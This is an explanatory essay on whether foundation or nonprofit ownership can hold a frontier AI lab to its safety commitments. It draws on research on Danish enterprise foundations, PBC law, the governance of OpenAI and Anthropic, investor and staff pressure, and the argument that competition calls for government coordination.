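# Can foundation ownership lock a frontier AI lab to its safety mission?

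## What foundation ownership is and what it would have to do for an AI lab

Under foundation ownership, a nonprofit body with no owners or members of its own controls a business. The arrangement is old and mostly European. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in Denmark in 1876, and it still controls the Carlsberg Group. Other foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the German engineering company Robert Bosch and the Swiss watchmaker Rolex. Most of these foundations spend the company's profits on research or charity. Frontier AI labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, have borrowed parts of the idea for a different reason. Their founders said they wanted to develop a dangerous technology carefully, and they needed investors' money to do it.

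Suppose a lab has published a safety commitment, a promise to test, delay, restrict or stop a model under stated conditions. Its new model does badly in testing, so the promise requires the lab to hold it back. Investors want it released because a rival is about to launch and every month of delay costs them money. The decision belongs to the directors and to the chief executive, whom the directors can fire. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, so investors who lose patience can vote in a board more willing to release the model. They can't do this if a foundation chooses the directors. Whether foundation ownership can serve as a mission lock, a legal arrangement that makes a company's purpose hard for later owners or managers to abandon, then depends on whether investors have other ways to get the model released and whether the foundation insists that the lab keep its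 promise.

### An owner that nobody owns

The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a template statute that national legislators can adopt in whole or in part, defines a foundation as a legal entity with no owners, members or shareholders. It can own property and sign contracts in its own name, and its founder has permanently given up the assets put into it. It serves one or more purposes chosen by the founder, and a governing board acts for it and for those purposes. An enterprise foundation, called an "industrial foundation" in older writing, is a foundation that holds a controlling stake in a business.

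An entrepreneur or a family typically gives the shares in a company to a new foundation and writes a charter that fixes the foundation's purpose, such as funding medical research, looking after the company, or both. Heirs cannot inherit the shares afterwards, and a hostile bidder cannot buy the foundation, because nobody holds a stake in it that they could sell. The foundation's board votes the shares at the company's general meeting and so picks the company's directors. Members of the foundation's board usually elect their own successors. The board cannot rewrite the charter at will. Under the model law, it may amend the charter only if circumstances have changed significantly and a court or public authority approves. The model law's drafters describe the result, in Philea's *Foundations can do more than philanthropy* (2026), as "an asset-owning institution without owners".

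The board is disinterested because of the non-distribution constraint, the rule that a nonprofit may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann introduced the term in 1980. A foundation can be very rich and its board members can draw a fee, but they receive no dividends and are no better off if the company doubles in value. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, describe this as a complete separation of two rights that a share normally carries together. Voting rights are the power to make decisions, above all to choose directors, and cash-flow rights are the claim on profits. An ordinary investor holds both and votes with the profits in mind, while a foundation's board members vote without any personal claim on the profits.

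A company can also separate voting rights from profit rights in its own share structure. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) gives the example of Triodos, a Dutch bank whose investors hold depository receipts while a foundation keeps the votes. At the American clothing company Patagonia, a trust holds the votes and a separate nonprofit directs 98% of the profits to environmental causes. Some companies create a board-electing share, which carries the right to choose directors but little or no claim on profits. Separating the rights matters more to an AI lab than to a brewery, because a lab has to sell large claims on its future profits to pay for computing power, and this lets it do so without selling the votes.

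A foundation can control a company while owning less than half of it. The European Law Institute's drafters presume control where a foundation holds a majority of the votes, but they accept less where the other shareholders are scattered. Schröder and Thomsen, who study listed companies, set the threshold at 20% of the votes, provided the foundation is the largest owner. So outside investors may well own most of a company classified as "foundation-owned" in the statistics.

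### Common in Denmark, rare in America

Foundation ownership carries more economic weight in Denmark than anywhere else. According to Thomsen's (2026) review of research on the Danish model, *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, foundation-owned companies account for more than 6% of Danish employment, more than 12% of value added, over 30% of business research and development, and more than half of the value of the Danish stock market. Denmark has nearly 1,000 foundation-controlled companies, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*, but about 100 large foundations account for more than 95% of the economic activity.

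Germany has far more enterprise foundations than Denmark, but their combined economic weight is smaller. Bosch is the best-known foundation-owned company in Germany, as Ikea is in Sweden and Rolex is in Switzerland. The model is rare worldwide. Thomsen very roughly estimates that there are 2,500 enterprise foundations and 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies, or about 0.002% of all companies. It is rare because an owner has to give away most of a fortune, which may disappoint their children. High taxes on private wealth once made this less of a sacrifice in Denmark and Sweden, but now that Denmark has cut those taxes, far fewer owners there choose it.

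The research on these companies calls for some caution because there is little of it, much of it comes from Thomsen and his colleagues at Copenhagen Business School, and the Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and other enterprise foundations have helped pay for it. Thomsen acknowledges in Copenhagen Business School's *New CBS centre to shed light on the Danish ownership model* that what makes the model work is "still somewhat a mystery".

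Tax law explains much of why foundation ownership is rare in the United States. Congress decided in 1969 that rich donors were using foundations to hold on to their companies while the charities saw little of the money. Since then a private foundation, roughly a nonprofit that gets most of its funds from one donor or a few, has faced a tax of up to 200% if it holds more than 20% of a company's voting stock and does not sell the excess in time. Congress later added the Newman's Own exception, named after the food company. It applies only if the foundation owns the whole business, the business pays over all its net operating income, and the donor's family does not control both the foundation and the business. This doesn't help an AI lab, which could have no outside shareholders and would have to hand over its operating income instead of spending it on the next model. But a public charity, which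 draws on many donors or belongs to a category such as hospitals or universities, can control a company with few restrictions, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent took that path. Eldar and Ørberg think American law guards against the wrong danger. They see the danger as investors in the company gaining influence over the nonprofit, and say the law has few safeguards against this outside the private-foundation rules.

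### Two reasons to control a company

Nonprofits control companies for two quite different reasons, and evidence about one sort of company does not carry over easily to the other.

Eldar and Ørberg call a company an income-generating for-profit if a nonprofit controls it to fund charitable work. Novo Nordisk is the standard case. The company sells diabetes and weight-loss drugs to make money, much as its competitors do, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation spends its share on grants. In 2024 the foundation received about $0.8 billion in dividends from the company and the foundation's other investments, and it made about $1.2 billion in grants. If the company were run no better or worse than any other drug maker, the foundation could still do everything its charter requires.

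A socially oriented for-profit is a company that a nonprofit controls so that the business itself pursues a social mission. The Greyston Foundation owns all of the Greyston Bakery in the United States, which hires people without interviews, applications or background checks so that someone with a prison record or a long gap in employment can get a job. The charitable work is how the bakery operates. If its managers started screening applicants, the bakery might make more money, but the foundation would lose its main reason for owning it.

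Mission drift, a gradual or sudden departure from the stated purpose, therefore takes a different form in each type of for-profit. With an income-generating for-profit, the risk is *nonprofit* mission drift, in which the money never reaches the people it was meant for because the company keeps reinvesting it or the foundation holds on to it. This used to be common. A Danish government survey found that 64.4% of enterprise foundations paid out nothing in 1982, and Parliament tightened the law soon after. A socially oriented for-profit risks *for-profit* mission drift, in which it pursues profit and neglects the mission, a constant temptation because the mission costs money.

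Outside investors make the second problem much worse than the first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk's outside investors both want the company to be profitable, so they have little to disagree about except when to take the money out. But in a socially oriented company, spending on the mission reduces investors' returns.

A safety-focused AI lab is a socially oriented for-profit because its mission lies in how it builds and releases its own models. A foundation cannot make up for a disastrous release by giving grants. Eldar and Ørberg put Anthropic in this class, along with OpenAI as it was before its 2025 restructuring. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the directors. Eldar and Ørberg read OpenAI's restructuring as a shift toward the income-generating model, although the OpenAI Foundation still has a Safety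 and Security Committee that oversees safety and can halt a model release.

Even within this class, a lab is a hard case. An inspector can check whom a bakery hires, but nobody has a comparable measure for responsible AI development, so Eldar and Ørberg doubt that certification would work. A precise safety commitment helps somewhat, because an outsider given access can at least check whether the lab ran the tests it promised and what it did with the results.

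Precedents are also scarce. Eldar and Ørberg's list of sample companies has fourteen income-generating for-profits under European enterprise-foundation law and only two socially oriented ones, Triodos and Det Norske Veritas. Det Norske Veritas is a Norwegian group that certifies safety in shipping and energy, often where regulation is weak or absent. It is about the closest match to a safety-minded lab among the old foundation-owned companies, but its foundation holds all the votes and it does not need billions of dollars a year from investors.

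### Why a public benefit corporation is not enough

OpenAI and Anthropic are also both public benefit corporations (PBCs), US companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. This helps somewhat, because directors who hold back a profitable model can tell an angry shareholder that the law requires them to weigh more than profit.

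PBC status is a weak lock. Directors must balance the interests, but no rule sets how much weight each one gets, so directors who release the model can usually defend that decision too. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. The people whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue on that ground. Since 2020, the board and a simple majority of the voting shares have been able to drop PBC status, unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. PBC status also doesn't change who elects the directors. Without some further arrangement, the shareholders elect them, which returns control to the investors who wanted the model released.

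### What a lock has to do

Giving a foundation the power to choose directors addresses that last weakness, but it protects a safety commitment only if three separate things go right.

The foundation, its purpose and its control of the lab all have to last at least as long as the danger from AI does. A foundation can survive and still give up its control. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, owned the drug company Wellcome until its trustees decided that a diversified portfolio would serve the charity better, and in 1995 they sold their remaining shares to Glaxo. The trust is now one of the largest nonprofits in Europe and has done very well as a funder of research, but a lock on the company's conduct would have ended with the sale.

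The foundation also has to keep control while the company raises money. When a company sells new shares, existing owners hold a smaller percentage of it, which is known as dilution. If a foundation owns 60 of a company's 100 shares and the company issues 50 more to investors, the foundation's stake falls from 60% to 40%, and it can lose a vote. A share that carries the right to elect the board avoids this problem, because new investors get a claim on profits but no say over the board. Investors still have bargaining power, however, and one who is about to put in the next ten billion dollars can ask the foundation to give up that share as a condition.

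Finally, the foundation's board has to use its control even when doing so costs money. It must be willing to back directors who hold a model back, or replace directors who won't, while revenue goes to a competitor and staff threaten to leave. Eldar and Ørberg warn that the nonprofit's voting control may become "effectively meaningless" where a company relies on an outside investor for capital, recruitment and other resources. The foundations behind breweries and drug makers seldom face so stark a choice, since looking after the company usually also protects the foundation's income. For a lab's foundation the two aims could conflict, and the board would then have to give up the income.

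## The case that a foundation owner can protect a safety mission

The scholars who make the case for foundation ownership were mostly thinking about breweries, drug makers and shipping companies. In *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (2013), Steen Thomsen and Henry Hansmann set out to explain why foundation-owned companies do so well. They found that those in the Nordic countries were about as profitable as listed companies with ordinary investors, although economic theory predicts that they should struggle because a foundation's directors gain very little from making sure the company is well run.

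Part of their explanation is that people can trust an owner with no personal stake in the profits. The argument for putting an AI lab under a foundation starts from the same idea.

### Promises the owner has little reason to break

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can gain by giving up some of its options, because others will then believe its promises. For example, a company might promise its staff secure jobs to win their loyalty. Once they have given it their best years, it can make more money by laying them off. Staff who expect this hold something back from the start, which leaves the company worse off than if it couldn't break its promise. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) argues that foundation ownership commits a company in this way.

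A foundation has no owners of its own who can demand dividends while its lab spends six months on extra testing. Families can be patient owners too, but their patience may run out when the shares pass to grandchildren who have never worked in the business and would rather have the cash.

Nobody can buy the company without the foundation's consent either. This matters even if nobody bids. Thomsen and colleagues draw on models by the economist Jeremy Stein, in which managers who fear a takeover cut spending that shareholders cannot observe to raise this year's profit. Safety testing is an obvious candidate, because investors can see launch dates and revenue but can't easily see whether the lab skipped tests.

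The founder's instructions also bind later boards, because they cannot freely rewrite the charter. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) explains that a Danish foundation needs a government regulator's approval for any extraordinary business decision that might stop it from fulfilling its purpose. The regulator can demand information, send in an outside auditor or lawyer and, in rare cases, replace the board, but it cannot overrule ordinary business decisions. For a lab, this protection would work only if the charter described the safety mission clearly enough for a regulator to tell when the board had abandoned it.

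With these restrictions in place, outsiders have more reason to believe the company's promises. The economist Colin Mayer argued in 2013 that committed long-term shareholders consider the distant effects of their decisions because they expect to face them. A lab with such an owner might more easily hire researchers who care about safety, and those researchers might be more willing to report bad test results if they expected the directors to act on them. Regulators and the public could trust its safety commitments more. A rival might even agree to slow down if it believed the lab would do the same.

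Some evidence suggests that people trust foundation-owned companies. In his 2026 review, Thomsen reports that after Denmark reformed parental leave in 2002, the leave taken by staff at foundation-owned companies rose by 1.3 to 2 weeks more than at comparable family-owned ones. Lenders also ask foundation-owned companies for less collateral and attach fewer conditions to loans. Thomsen acknowledges that ownership may not be the cause, since founders who already value long relationships may be the ones who choose foundations. These promises are also fairly cheap to keep compared with a safety commitment that might cost a frontier lab billions.

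Hansmann's older theory of nonprofits gives another reason to think foundation ownership might suit a lab. He argued in 1980 that nonprofits make sense where customers cannot judge what they are getting. Someone paying for a relative's nursing-home care, for example, may prefer a home whose managers cannot pocket what they save by skimping. Beer drinkers can judge what they buy, so Hansmann and Thomsen conclude that a brewery's foundation protects the founder, who wants the company to carry on after his death and won't be able to check on it then. But the public can't judge how dangerous an unreleased AI model is, so the theory fits a lab better than it fits most of the companies they studied. The theory also predicts a drawback, since managers who cannot profit from savings have less reason to look for them.

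### What a delay is worth, and to whom

In a hypothetical example, a lab worth $1 trillion has a new model ready. Delaying it for more testing would cost the lab $5 billion and cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would destroy the lab and do $20 trillion of harm to other people.

The delay costs $5 billion. It is worth one-thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to shareholders. Waiting would leave them $4 billion worse off, so an owner who wants profit releases the model. An owner bound to the public mission counts the value to everyone, which is one-thousandth of $21 trillion, or $21 billion. That owner waits, and the world is $16 billion better off on average.

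The threat of lawsuits doesn't close this gap, because shareholders have limited liability and can lose no more than their shares are worth. Once the disaster has wiped out the company, the victims bear most of the remaining harm.

On these figures, the choice of owner matters only for some reductions in risk. Shareholders would accept the same $5 billion delay if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 200, since they would then save more than they spent. The owner bound to the public mission would accept it for any cut greater than 1 in 4,200. If the testing would remove a 1-in-100 risk, both owners would wait, and foundation ownership would make no difference. It changes the decision in the wide range between the two thresholds, where the delay is worthwhile for the public but not for shareholders.

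All of this depends on the foundation's purpose. Suppose instead that it owns a quarter of the lab to fund medical research. Its share of the cost of delay is $1.25 billion and its share of the benefit is $250 million, so it releases the model, as the other shareholders would. Its charter binds every later board, but only to raising money for research. The foundation might be a little more careful than ordinary investors because so much of its wealth is in one company, but it would still have to weigh the loss of the company at five times its market value before it chose to wait.

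Thomsen and Hansmann's account of why founders create these foundations makes this a serious problem for the analogy. They point out that a founder who mainly wanted to fund charity would tell the foundation to sell the company and spread its investments. A founder who forbids the sale wants the company itself to survive and prosper. Neither aim gives the foundation a reason to count the $20 trillion of harm to other people.

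Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School draw the same distinction for investors. According to *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, Altiorem's summary of their paper, they conclude that the good record of Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies exist to make money for beneficiaries, should not reassure investors in OpenAI. By the same logic, it shouldn't reassure people who hope OpenAI's foundation will overrule those investors. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

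### Advocates who apply the idea to AI labs

Steward-ownership is a broader idea than foundation ownership, and its supporters have applied it to AI more readily. The German Purpose Foundation introduced the term for companies controlled by people tied to the company's long-term purpose, through a foundation, trust or other device. On this view, profit is a means to the purpose. The Standard's *Steward model gives businesses purpose and helps them own it* lists OpenAI as a recent adopter, alongside Bosch, Ikea and the British retailer John Lewis. After OpenAI's nonprofit board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, some commentators blamed the nonprofit structure. Transformative Private Law responded that OpenAI had "a type of steward ownership structure" and that such companies had existed for many years. The Purpose Foundation published an article on the lessons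 of the episode two months later.

Advocates who list OpenAI alongside Ikea and Bosch tend to hide the difference between an owner that has no ordinary shareholders and one that will sacrifice profit to protect outsiders.

Campaigners for nonprofit control of OpenAI were more precise about what the nonprofit was for. In *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed a plan to move control of the technology to a for-profit company. They wrote that OpenAI "is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission". Its mission was to ensure that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits humanity. ProMarket similarly argued that the plan could leave the nonprofit as one of the richest grant-makers in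 the country, although its primary purpose had been to control how OpenAI developed AI. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, published by Tech Policy Press, also criticized the plan and noted that the business's legal duty to the mission came before any commercial interest. In the delay example, directors under that duty would have to start from the $21 billion, while directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh it against the shareholders' loss.

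Thomsen made a related claim in a 2026 op-ed in Børsen, *Verdens værste virksomhed overgår til fondseje* ("The world's worst company passes to foundation ownership"). The op-ed discusses Purdue Pharma, the American drug maker at the centre of the opioid crisis, and presents its move to foundation ownership as a sign that the model can help with some large problems. Thomsen's university, Copenhagen Business School, wrote in a summary of an article by Ørberg and Eldar that foundation ownership can give AI companies both long-term control over their mission and more strategic flexibility.

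### Why a separate board may govern better

Somebody has to estimate that the delay would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000. The people who know the model best work for the lab, and many of them want it released. If the foundation's board consists of the lab's directors, they will be reviewing a decision they have already made.

Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied this problem in ordinary companies. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, they introduced the term "managerial distance" for how distinct a foundation's identity is from its company's. At one extreme, the same people sit on both boards, the foundation has no office or staff, and the only difference is which body the directors say they are acting for. At the other extreme, the foundation has its own board, staff and premises, and oversees several companies.

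The published study, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, covers 110 Danish companies. An earlier manuscript, Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018), sets out the measure, by then renamed the Foundation Governance Index, and the results for 2003 to 2008. A foundation scores one point for each of these features:

- no more than two members of its board also sit on the company's board
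- the company has outside shareholders whose shares do not trade publicly
- the company has shares listed on the stock exchange
- the foundation owns more than one company
- the foundation and the company have different addresses
- the charter states a general charitable purpose

The highest possible score is five, because the index treats private outside ownership and a stock-market listing as alternatives. Hansmann and Thomsen compared the scores with return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything a company owns. Companies that shared at most two board members with the foundation earned 6.4%, against 3.8% for the rest. After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, each extra point on the index was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average return of 5%.

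Returns were highest where up to a quarter of the foundation's board, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board. They were lower where the two were completely separate. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that some overlap keeps the foundation informed without letting the company's managers dominate it. Changes of chief executive were also more likely under foundations with higher scores, with some evidence that the link was stronger when profits were poor. A lab's foundation would need to be similarly willing to replace people, since that is its main way of stopping a release.

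Profitable companies might be better able to afford separate boards and offices. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 foundations. Those scores predicted profits from 2003 to 2008, while high profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores later. This is decent evidence that governance affects profits, though a single year's profit is a noisy measure. But the link disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time. They discount that test because the foundations' governance hardly changed during the period. That is fair, but their remaining evidence compares different companies, which may differ in ways the data didn't capture.

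They offer two explanations for the pattern and cannot tell them apart. A separate board may be harder for managers to win over and less prone to groupthink. Its members may also come to see themselves as "virtual owners", heirs to the founder with a duty to carry on his work. A fiduciary is someone who must act for another's benefit, and the published paper concludes that "pure fiduciaries can perform more efficiently than conventional economic models would predict".

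The study measured profit, which limits its relevance to an AI lab. A separate board may well be better at pursuing whatever goal the foundation has, but some items on the index would push a lab's foundation towards the wrong goal. A stock-market listing shows the board what investors think the company is worth every trading day, but there is no such price for safety. Outside shareholders add to the pressure for returns. Hansmann and Thomsen included a charitable purpose because they expected it to make directors seek profits to give away: "In effect, such foundations have a profit motive." The separate board and office are the parts worth copying, provided that the board's members have enough technical help to question what the lab tells them.

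### What the case predicts

If the commitment argument is right, foundations should rarely sell their companies, even at a high price, and those companies should outlast companies with other kinds of owners. If many foundations have sold their companies, rewritten their charters or given up control to get funding, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

The delay example also requires foundation-owned companies to give up profit to spare outsiders from harm, even when the company itself is in no danger. Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* states a version of this as a hypothesis, that foundations put environmental and social objectives ahead of maximising profit. Low debt and steady earnings would not confirm it, because a foundation that cared only about its own income might want those too. Giving up profit to protect outsiders should also be more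 common where the charter makes the company's conduct part of the mission than where the foundation exists to give grants.

If the case is right, AI labs controlled by a mission-bound foundation should keep expensive safety commitments more often than labs controlled by investors. Foundation directors should sometimes have stopped releases that investors wanted, and foundations with separate, well-informed boards should have done so more often than those whose board members also run the lab. The case also assumes that the pressure to drop commitments comes mainly from investors. If executives weaken a lab's commitments without pressure from investors, and the foundation's board lets them, taking votes away from investors will not have protected the mission.

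## Three objections: money, people and competition

Sceptics raise three objections to foundation ownership of AI labs. Some expect a foundation to lose its power to whoever pays for the next model. Others expect its directors to neglect their duties, or the lab's staff to want what investors want. A third group accepts that a foundation might keep its lab to the safety mission, but doubts that this would make anyone safer while rival labs carry on as before.

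### Whoever pays for the next model

Shareholders need votes to influence a company because it already has their money. Prospective investors can influence a frontier lab without votes by refusing to invest, because the lab nearly always has another round of funding to raise.

Suppose a foundation chooses all of a lab's directors, and the lab has enough cash for nine months. An investor offers $30 billion if the lab loosens its rules on releasing models. If the foundation refuses, it keeps full control, but the lab cannot afford its next model and loses most of its influence. A board that sincerely believes the world needs a careful lab at the frontier may well accept. The investor may not have to ask, since directors who expect to raise money soon know that holding back a model would put investors off.

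According to Eldar and Ørberg, a minority investor can come to steer a nonprofit-controlled company in two ways. The investor can make large donations to the nonprofit and expect favours in return, or the company can come to depend on the investor's money and other resources. Keeping investors off the nonprofit's board would help against influence gained through donations, although Eldar and Ørberg know of no country that explicitly requires it. It would do little about dependence. Microsoft, which held a 49% economic stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm, could also offer jobs to OpenAI's staff and build a competing business with them, and the formal independence of OpenAI's board did not protect against that.

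OpenAI has argued that its structure made it hard to raise enough money. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how the lab began in 2015 on donations, which eventually came to $137 million in cash. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors and staff could earn. Five years later it needed more than it had imagined, and it wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed that a public benefit corporation run and control the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

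OpenAI had a strong reason to make this argument. Its latest investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024). OpenAI's statement is good evidence of what those investors wanted, but weaker evidence that nobody would have invested on other terms.

Defenders can reply that investors may have minded the old structure's cap on profits much more than its nonprofit control. Fortune (2024) mentioned both the corporate structure and the cap as possible reasons some investors had stayed away. The cap limited how much investors could earn, while nonprofit control only stopped them from choosing the directors. OpenAI has since removed the cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all stockholders now share proportionally in any rise in the company's value,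 and the OpenAI Foundation still controls the company.

Investors who dislike foundation control can also ask for a lower price instead of refusing to invest. Suppose they would value an ordinary lab at $500 billion before investing $50 billion, which would buy them 9.1% of it. If a foundation controls the lab, they see a one-in-five chance that it will someday hold back a model and halve the lab's value. They therefore value the lab 10% lower, at $450 billion, and their $50 billion buys 10% of it. Foundation control reduces the existing owners' share by less than one percentage point.

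That calculation works only if enough investors are competing to buy. If a lab can get its money or computing power from only a few companies, they may want changes to its rules, whatever the price of the shares. A nonprofit can also keep formal control while the duties behind that control weaken. In a follow-up letter about a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in control, Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI might no longer have a legally enforceable obligation to put its charitable mission above everything else.

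### Directors who answer to nobody

Nobody can take over a foundation-owned company against the foundation's will. Supporters of foundation ownership count this as a strength, but an influential theory of why boards work suggests that it is also a weakness. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) explains how organisations survive when the people running them do not bear most of the financial results of their decisions. It argues that the managers who propose and carry out decisions should not also approve them, check how they went and set the rewards. A board with the power to fire the managers usually does that job.

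Somebody then has to make sure the board does its job. If the board of a listed company fails badly enough, a bidder can buy the shares and replace it. Fama and Jensen think this threat makes it fairly safe for such a board to consist of managers and outside experts the managers picked. But nobody can buy a nonprofit or use shares to vote out its directors. Fama and Jensen write that a nonprofit board of insiders and their chosen experts "would provide little assurance against collusion and expropriation of donations". Nonprofits therefore tend to keep managers off the board and fill it with major donors who serve without pay. These board members' continuing gifts reassure other donors that the board takes its work seriously.

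A lab's foundation would find this hard to copy. Most of the lab's money comes from investors, whom the foundation needs to keep off its board. The public has the most to lose from a dangerous model, but it has no seat on the board and makes no donations that it could withhold. Eldar and Ørberg would welcome donors who have no stake in the company, but they would help only if the lab has such donors and they understand AI well enough to question its managers.

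A board that nobody watches may become lazy. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) found in *Control Without Ownership* that nonprofit hospitals' boards scored relatively poorly on features that experts associate with good monitoring, such as independence and incentives. Courts offer little help, because the law lets few people sue a nonprofit's directors (*Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations*).

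Even diligent directors need the lab's staff to stay. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time, even when many shareholders want to keep them.

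Suppose a bidder offers $110 for a share worth $100 and plans to raise profits by polluting a river. A shareholder would give up $50 to save the river if the choice were hers alone. But her one share has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, so refusing to sell is worth only a tiny fraction of a cent to her, and she takes the $10 gain. If enough others do the same, the bidder wins. Boards that want to keep their jobs may start polluting before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. Hart and Zingales suggest an entrenched board, like that of a charitable foundation, as one remedy.

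According to the Harvard chapter, this remedy does not protect an AI lab from its "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who have a large stake in its future profits and whom it cannot do without. Startups have little cash, so they pay scarce engineers partly in shares. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff were able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Unhappy researchers can take their skills to a competitor, whereas unhappy ordinary shareholders can sell their shares without disrupting the company. Microsoft had similar power to the researchers because it supplied OpenAI's computing, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work.

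The chapter uses this to explain why OpenAI's board had to take Altman back in November 2023 after its staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. It suggests that the board was too far removed from staff and from Microsoft to foresee how they would react. If so, the separate boards that Hansmann and Thomsen favour have a drawback, although their results also suggest that sharing one or two directors is better than sharing none. The chapter says that its account of motives is speculative. Some employees may have backed Altman because they trusted him more than the directors, or thought his dismissal would harm the mission.

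A lab could tie its employees' share awards to safety, but somebody would have to measure safety, and awards that pay out after three years do little to discourage employees from creating risks that appear after ten. The chapter also considers unusual kinds of debt that would let a lab pay staff and suppliers in cash. A lab might issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or take out cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons those goals. The lab would have difficulty finding enough lenders who would accept such terms.

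Defenders can answer that people do not work only for money. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) argues that a clear purpose can replace much of the monitoring that shareholders do, because it gives managers direction and motivates employees. Staff who joined a lab for its safety mission might resist directors who dropped it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). This counts against the idea that staff want only what investors want. But the employees asked for tools that could slow every lab, and signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than watching one's shares lose value while a competitor moves ahead.

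Eldar and Ørberg reply that Hwang and Lund lump together companies that pursue a social mission and companies that only fund one. They doubt that Ikea and Carlsberg treat workers or the environment better than their rivals do. On Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers, Ikea scored 3.8 to Target's 3.6, but Carlsberg scored 3.7 to Heineken's 4.3. These ratings are a crude measure, but they show no clear advantage for foundation ownership.

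A public official could do some of the monitoring that an owner would otherwise do. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), California's attorney general oversees the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's entire board. This oversight would weaken Fama and Jensen's objection if the official had the staff and the will to intervene.

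### If rivals release anyway

Even if the foundation keeps its power and its directors use it to hold back a dangerous model, a rival may release a similar one a week later. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) wrote that "it does no good" for OpenAI or Anthropic to be cautious if competitors "plow ahead at breakneck speed". They add that a more profit-minded rival may attract more investment and hire away the careful lab's engineers. The foundation would then have changed which lab leads without making the technology safer.

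In the earlier example of a $1 trillion lab, a delay cost $5 billion and was worth $21 billion to everyone together. The example assumed that no rival would cause the disaster instead. If rivals' releases brought back half of the risk that the delay removed, waiting would be worth $10.5 billion, still more than its cost. If they brought back more than about 76% of it, waiting would be worth less than $5 billion, and even a foundation entirely faithful to its mission would release the model.

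How much of the risk comes back depends on the danger. If a particular model has a defect that makes it behave unpredictably, holding it back removes that danger whatever other labs do. If the danger is that the model can help someone build a biological weapon, and every leading model will soon be able to do this, the delay protects people only until the nearest rival catches up. The delay could still be useful if the rival is six months behind and testing takes six weeks.

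Many people who worry about competition conclude that governments must restrain all the labs at once. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, wrote from experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, called the current race between a handful of unencumbered companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The Harvard chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat "should not leave it to private ordering".

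The labs often agree. OpenAI stated in June 2026 that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's position states that a pause by one lab alone "would accomplish much less".

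Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. It quotes Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed the July statement, warning that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". The labs may be right about this, but the view is also convenient for them, since a company that waits for everyone else to stop can keep releasing models in the meantime.

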